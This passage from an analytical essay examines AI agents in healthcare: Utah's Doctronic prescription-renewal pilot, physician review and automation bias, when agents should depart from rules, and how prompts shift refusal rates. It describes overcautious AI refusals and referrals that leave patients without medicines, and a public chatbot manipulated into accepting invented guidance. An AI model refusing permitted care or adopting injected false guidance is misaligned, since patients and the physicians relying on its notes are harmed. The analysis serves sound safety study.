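Accounts of the second phase differ. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check 10% of cases. Either way, physicians must approve each prescription only in the first phase. A later review can find a mistake and help prevent the next one, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

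### The objections and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The signatories argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need changing, side effects or interactions may have appeared, or the drug may no longer work. Without this, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for years.

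The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. It invited the Board to examine the results and future proposals. This reply addresses the risk during the first phase, but it doesn't settle whether later phases would be safe, or whether a physician who reads an agent's notes has reassessed the patient in the way the Board meant.

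In its May memorandum, the office considered the problem of missing information. Doctronic's agent relies on a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A full medical record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it noted that pharmacists and telehealth services often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that strictly requiring one would exclude many people who have no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that the company record the reason if they decline.

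The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly justified this choice by arguing that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. Yet in the same memorandum, the office proposed new monitoring for several drugs still on the list. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, it called for questions about bleeding before each refill, current laboratory results and regular physician visits. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

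The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals under the pilot from the cap.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals unless independent evidence shows that they are safe and effective. It argued that agreement between the agent and the reviewing physicians does not establish safety on its own. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily.

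### What the agreement rates measure

In May, the state had published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

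The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Reviewers considered this appropriate in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to the Board, officials reported that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other.

These figures suggest that the agent and the physicians draw similar conclusions from the same information. But the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so if that information omitted a patient's new kidney disease, the agent and both physicians could agree on a harmful renewal. The sample was also small, and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

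Doctronic could use the results to make its agent less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines. Tuning would change the agent after the state had measured its agreement rate, so physicians would need to check the new version before anyone relied on that rate. The legal scholar Michelle Mello has raised a related concern that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes this as scope creep.

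### Where the pilot stands

The state has tightened the conditions for moving to the second phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. Now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move. Even with no failures among those 250, the 95% upper bound on the group's failure rate would be 1.2%.

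The office has also removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines, and set up a working group with the Board. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must have malpractice cover or insure itself. These terms make somebody answerable for a mistake, but the named physician may not have read the prescription.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, still describes a physician approving every renewal. The state gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026, and the office must decide on any continuation. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

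Utah has allowed another company, Nolla Health, to use AI to start new treatment for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the AI can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they are sent. After that, the physician checks at least 10% each month. These drugs carry less risk than a blood thinner, so reducing review this soon is easier to justify. The Board also met the company before approval and chose the physician who oversees the reviews.

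### The public chatbot and the clinician's notes

In early 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported that Doctronic's public chatbot had accepted invented guidance. According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), Doctronic and the state of Utah replied that the prescribing pilot ran on a separate system with stronger safeguards.

If the systems are separate, a failure in the public chatbot doesn't show that the pilot would renew the wrong prescription. On its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office mentions an outside test of the pilot that found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. It concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the agent from dispensing controlled substances. Only the conclusion about hard stops covers people who set out to deceive the agent, and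 it applies only to controlled substances.

The reply doesn't address what happens when the public chatbot passes notes to a clinician. Doctronic also runs a telehealth service that sends patients to physicians after an AI consultation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If the chatbot accepted a false guideline and repeated it in its notes, the false advice could reach a physician with full authority to prescribe. The pilot's drug list and hard stops would not apply to a prescription written by the physician.

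The deployer can't assume that the physician will notice the mistake, though the physician might well do so, especially if it involved a familiar drug. The deployer's software could label each statement in the notes as coming from the patient, an approved guideline or the model.

### How much protection a reviewer adds

A clinician can notice things that no one programmed the software to detect, such as a patient who seems to be describing somebody else's illness. But how well approval works depends on the reviewer's attention and information. In the g-AMIE study, the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Independent physicians rated the reviewers' decisions favourably in half of the cases, and most often complained that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

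g-AMIE's notes scored higher than the clinicians' notes for readability, completeness and accuracy, and a complete-looking note gives a busy doctor fewer reasons to open the transcript. The study doesn't establish that polished writing caused these mistakes, however. Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This saving is one of the main reasons to use such a system, but a deployer that tries to increase it may leave physicians too little time to find mistakes.

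Suppose 2% of the Leeds agent's drafts are wrong. A doctor who catches 80% of the mistakes lets through four wrong drafts in every 1,000. If she comes to trust the agent more and catches only 40%, she lets through 12, although the agent hasn't changed. Her approval rate would rise slightly, and the practice might take that as a sign of improvement.

The practice can measure the reviewer's attention by occasionally adding a draft with a known mistake, such as a missed allergy, and seeing whether she rejects it. The software must prevent these test drafts from reaching a pharmacy. In at least a sample of cases, the practice can also show her the parent's own words and ask for her decision before showing her the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, but the practice learns whether she reaches the same conclusion independently or only approves what she reads.

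## When a rule should give way

The Utah Medical Licensing Board feared that an agent renewing prescriptions could keep a patient on a drug that no longer suited them. This can happen even when the agent follows all its rules. Doctors sometimes depart from guidelines on purpose, and this can benefit patients, so a deployer has to decide whether its agent may ever do the same.

### The argument for strict obedience

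A deployer could defend a ban on all departures like this:

1. The deployer answers for what the agent does, so the deployer should decide what it may do.
2. The agent can't verify what users tell it.
3. An exception open to honest users is open to dishonest ones too.
4. Therefore the agent should never depart from its rules.

Accountability alone doesn't justify having the agent follow a badly written rule, because the Leeds practice is accountable for harm the agent causes by following that rule, just as it is for harm from breaking a good one. The practice still has reason to stop the agent from treating patients based on a guess about what the practice would have wanted, because nobody there could know in advance what the agent would do.

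The claim about verification is only partly true. The agent can't see whether a girl has pus on her tonsils, but it can read in her record, which her parents can't edit, that she has kidney disease. It can also act safely on some unverified statements, such as the reported penicillin allergy.

Whether a dishonest user can exploit an exception depends on what the exception gives them. If the agent prescribes opioids to anyone who reports terrible pain, people will learn to lie about being in pain. But someone who invents chest pain and is told to call 999 gains nothing, since they could have called anyway. Such lies waste clinicians' time, and a few people might use them to jump a queue, but they don't get anyone a dangerous treatment.

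The conclusion also follows only if the agent must either apply the rule or overrule it, but the agent could instead stop and hand the case over. So the argument establishes only that an agent shouldn't supply what its rules forbid just because a user has given it a reason.

### A harmful first-line drug

Suppose the Leeds practice extends its agent to cover gout and supplies a one-line excerpt with an instruction to offer naproxen for a flare and no mention of exceptions. A 74-year-old man writes about a swollen toe. His record lists heart failure, advanced kidney disease and a blood thinner. Naproxen could worsen his heart failure and damage his kidneys further, and combined with the blood thinner it could cause serious bleeding.

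If somebody dropped the exceptions while shortening the guideline, an agent that drafts naproxen is following the excerpt but violating the full guideline. The practice can fix this by restoring the missing line to the excerpt. But the guideline itself may not cover the combination. In *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention*, Arts, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2017) measured their software's success mainly by guideline adherence, yet they called perfect adherence undesirable because most guidelines don't account for complex patients with several conditions.

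No panel can list every combination of illnesses beforehand, so it is too easy to blame every bad outcome on a missing exception. The practice can cover the gaps with a rule that the agent drafts nothing and passes the case to a doctor if anything in the record suggests that the recommended drug would be dangerous. The agent then uses its general medical knowledge to decide when to stop, but not to pick another drug. It will miss some dangers, which is a reason to keep the ordinary interaction check as well.

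### An emergency on the booking line

The practice also runs an agent that is only allowed to book appointments. A man asks it to move Tuesday's blood test. He adds that one side of his face has drooped since breakfast and he can't grip his cup. These are signs of a stroke, and treatment works best when it starts quickly. An agent that follows its instructions literally would offer him a new appointment on Thursday at ten without addressing his symptoms.

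This rule is incomplete too, but I doubt anyone would accept that as a defence of the reply. A receptionist with the same job description would tell him to call 999, and the practice would be appalled if she didn't. Whoever limited the agent to bookings wanted to stop it giving medical advice, and was not thinking about strokes. Some model developers also don't let a deployer stop the agent from telling people about emergency services.

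The agent doesn't need a diagnosis here. If the man turns out to have a harmless facial palsy, the result is an unnecessary ambulance call. The agent also departs only slightly from the rule, because it adds one instruction and then leaves the matter to people who can examine him. The practice should still write the exception down and test it, since it can't count on every future model to make the exception unprompted.

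### Why clinicians depart on purpose

*Improving medical decision making* (Arts, 2016) reviewed earlier research on intentional departures from guidelines. The reasons were sometimes valid, and concerned patients' preferences and contraindications. The later paper by Arts and colleagues makes the stronger claim that physicians often have good reasons for departing from them.

Other surveys found a mix of reasons for not following guidelines. In *Perceived adherence and associated barriers to the national atopic dermatitis guideline*, GPs most often cited patients' behaviour (65.6%), followed by patients' preferences (31.5%) and recommendations that didn't apply to certain groups (29.5%). Only 6.6% disagreed with the content. In *Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria*, 43.9% of the 339 physicians who didn't fully follow guidelines on chronic hives said they relied more on their own experience.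 An agent can ask about preferences and check for contraindications, but it has no comparable experience of its own patients, and even for a doctor, experience is a weak reason to depart from a guideline.

Reviewers have tried to judge how many departures were justified, with wildly different results.

| What clinicians departed from | Departures judged justified |
|---|---|
| Quality measures for chronic disease and prevention, United States | 93.6% of 614 |
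| A specialist board's advice on myeloma patients | All 28 |
| Guidelines for common infections, India | 60 of 623 |
| Computer alerts about prescriptions, 23 studies | 29.4% to 100%, depending on the study |

The American figure comes from Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010), which summarises a study by Persell and colleagues. In that study, doctors entered a medical reason for each exception, and a panel reviewed it. *Rationality of Prescriptions by Rational Use of Medicine Consensus Approach* describes the Indian committee, which judged every prescription that did not match the guideline, whether or not the doctor had meant to depart from it. Most of the unacceptable prescriptions involved antibiotics. This difference in method probably explains part of the gap, since doctors who have to state a reason have at least thought of one,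 but the countries and illnesses differ too.

*Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations in Patients with Multiple Myeloma* found that all 28 departures from the board's advice were justified. This result is weaker than it looks, because the patient had made the decision in 21 of those cases and reviewers could hardly call that unjustified. The board had also written its advice for that particular patient, so a doctor had less to correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found that even among drug interaction warnings, the share of overrides that were justified ranged from 0% to 95%.

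None of this shows that a model's departures from guidelines would be justified as often as a doctor's. Some good reasons for departing depend on knowledge that a model is unlikely to have. *Prevalence and correlates of paediatric guideline non-adherence for initial empirical care* reports that physicians in Pakistan said they purposely avoid first-line antibiotics because resistance is so common there. The study still had to count this as non-adherence. Unell and colleagues rejected real treatments as an answer key because doctors' choices also reflect patients' preferences, drug supplies and hospital protocols.

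### Strong and conditional recommendations

A guideline panel makes a strong recommendation when it expects almost all informed patients to want the treatment, and a conditional one when reasonable patients would make different choices. If a patient declines a conditionally recommended drug, their care still follows the guideline. The agent should explain the choice and record the patient's decision.

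A strong recommendation leaves less room for a patient's preferences, although the patient can always refuse treatment. It doesn't necessarily leave less room for contraindications, because its strength reflects the panel's confidence about the patients it had in mind, and the man with gout may not be one of them. An agent that allowed no exceptions to strong recommendations could harm patients the panel hadn't considered.

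Researchers measure adherence in different ways. According to *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy*, some studies count only strong recommendations, and some classify a physiotherapist as adherent at a threshold of 75% or 80%. Readers can't interpret a vendor's claim of "95% adherence" unless they know which recommendations the vendor counted and what threshold, if any, it used.

### The price of firmness

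When a deployer tells its agent to be stricter, the agent may get better at recognising requests it should refuse, or it may just refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the agent refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses needlessly. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. The criterion, c, measures the general tendency to refuse, which is stronger when c is lower.

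Take three invented agents that each receive 1,000 requests, of which 50 are unsafe.

| Agent | H | F | d′ | c | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 8 | 151 |
| Same ability, firmer | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | 3 | 293 |
| Better ability | 93% | 7% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 63 |

The firmer agent stops about five more unsafe requests than the original but turns away about 140 more people it should have helped. It would score the same as the better agent on a test that contained only unsafe requests.

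Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured which of these changes a system prompt produces. They wrote 72 prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, at three levels of clarity with three wordings for each level. They kept the requests fixed and tested 13 models, ten of them on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

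The choice of model affected discriminability by far the most. The prompt's priority had a much larger effect on the models' lean toward refusing or answering than on discriminability. Its effect size (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.286 for the lean and 0.080 for discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusal than when it stressed answering.

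Clearer instructions had a similar effect.

| Prompt | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Explicit conditions | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Explicit, with a default for uncertain cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

The differences in d′ were not statistically significant. In percentages, a model with the average values in the top row would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones, while a model with those in the bottom row would refuse 80% and 5.8%. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but if 50 in 1,000 requests are unsafe, the second model would stop two or three more of them and needlessly refuse about 12 more people.

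The requests were general safety tests, not medical ones, and the three newest commercial models answered only 28 to 30 each. A small model classified the replies, and its final labels matched a human rater's on 68.6% of 105 responses. Any reply that wasn't a refusal, including a safe alternative or a clarifying question, counted as a failure to refuse, so a medical agent that responded to an unsafe request with the right question would be marked as failing. The prompts also set priorities without adding facts about the case. A prompt that supplies a guideline, or tells the agent to ask about transplant tablets, gives the model a new way to distinguish patients, and I expect it to improve discriminability more than another sentence about caution would.

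Medical AI systems sometimes refuse requests or refer patients needlessly. In Utah's pilot, reviewers thought 31% of the agent's referrals to a physician were too cautious, which is about 9% of all the requests it handled. In one prompt-injection test, the medical model Meditron-70B refused 16.0% of harmless questions, and 33.6% once the researchers had combined their defences. A patient who can't renew a blood pressure drug may go without it, so needless refusals can harm patients as well as inconvenience them.

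### Three policies

The practice could tell its agent to always obey the rule, to use its own judgement, or to follow the rule but escalate when the rule doesn't seem to fit.

| Policy | Man with gout | Man with stroke signs | Parent demanding penicillin for a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey always | Drafts naproxen | Moves the blood test | Refuses |
| Let the model judge | Probably suggests another drug | Tells him to call 999 | May give in |
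| Keep the rule, escalate | Drafts nothing and alerts a doctor | Tells him to call 999 | Refuses and offers a call |

Strict obedience is predictable, but like a badly encoded rule, it makes the agent repeat a mistake until somebody notices. A doctor reviewing drafts might catch the naproxen, but nobody reviews the booking agent's replies before the man with the drooping face reads them.

Letting the model judge when to depart from a guideline would handle many unforeseen cases well, and stronger models will handle more of them. But a model may mistake a local rule for an error. If it is free to overrule its guideline, it could apply the American statin threshold for people with diabetes instead of the British one. An insistent parent could also persuade it to make an exception, because it has to decide each time whether her reason is good enough.

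Escalation delays the patient's care and takes up the time of whoever receives the case. The man with gout may spend a weekend in pain because no doctor is free until Monday. The American reviewers of exceptions took less than five minutes per case, but needed 65 reviews for each change in care, which could come to more than five hours of work. Busy clinicians also stop looking at notifications. In the Dutch trial by Arts and colleagues, GPs opened 188 of 3,848 notifications. One group had to type a reason before declining advice, and this produced only one usable reason for departing from the guideline. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found only 28 of 382 medication alerts clinically relevant, though the researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override.

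Escalation still seems the best of the three for treatment decisions, provided the practice keeps it narrow. The agent should escalate because of a specific conflict, such as naproxen for a patient with kidney disease, and not because a case seems unusual. The doctor should receive the rule and the conflicting fact together, so she can decide in a minute or two. Each case also needs a deadline and a second person to receive it if the first doesn't respond. An emergency can't wait for a reply, so the agent has to send the patient directly to 999.

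The practice can then use the escalations to correct its rules. If doctors keep changing naproxen to something else for patients with kidney disease, the clinical lead can add the exception through the authenticated channel, so the next such patient won't have to wait for someone to identify it again.
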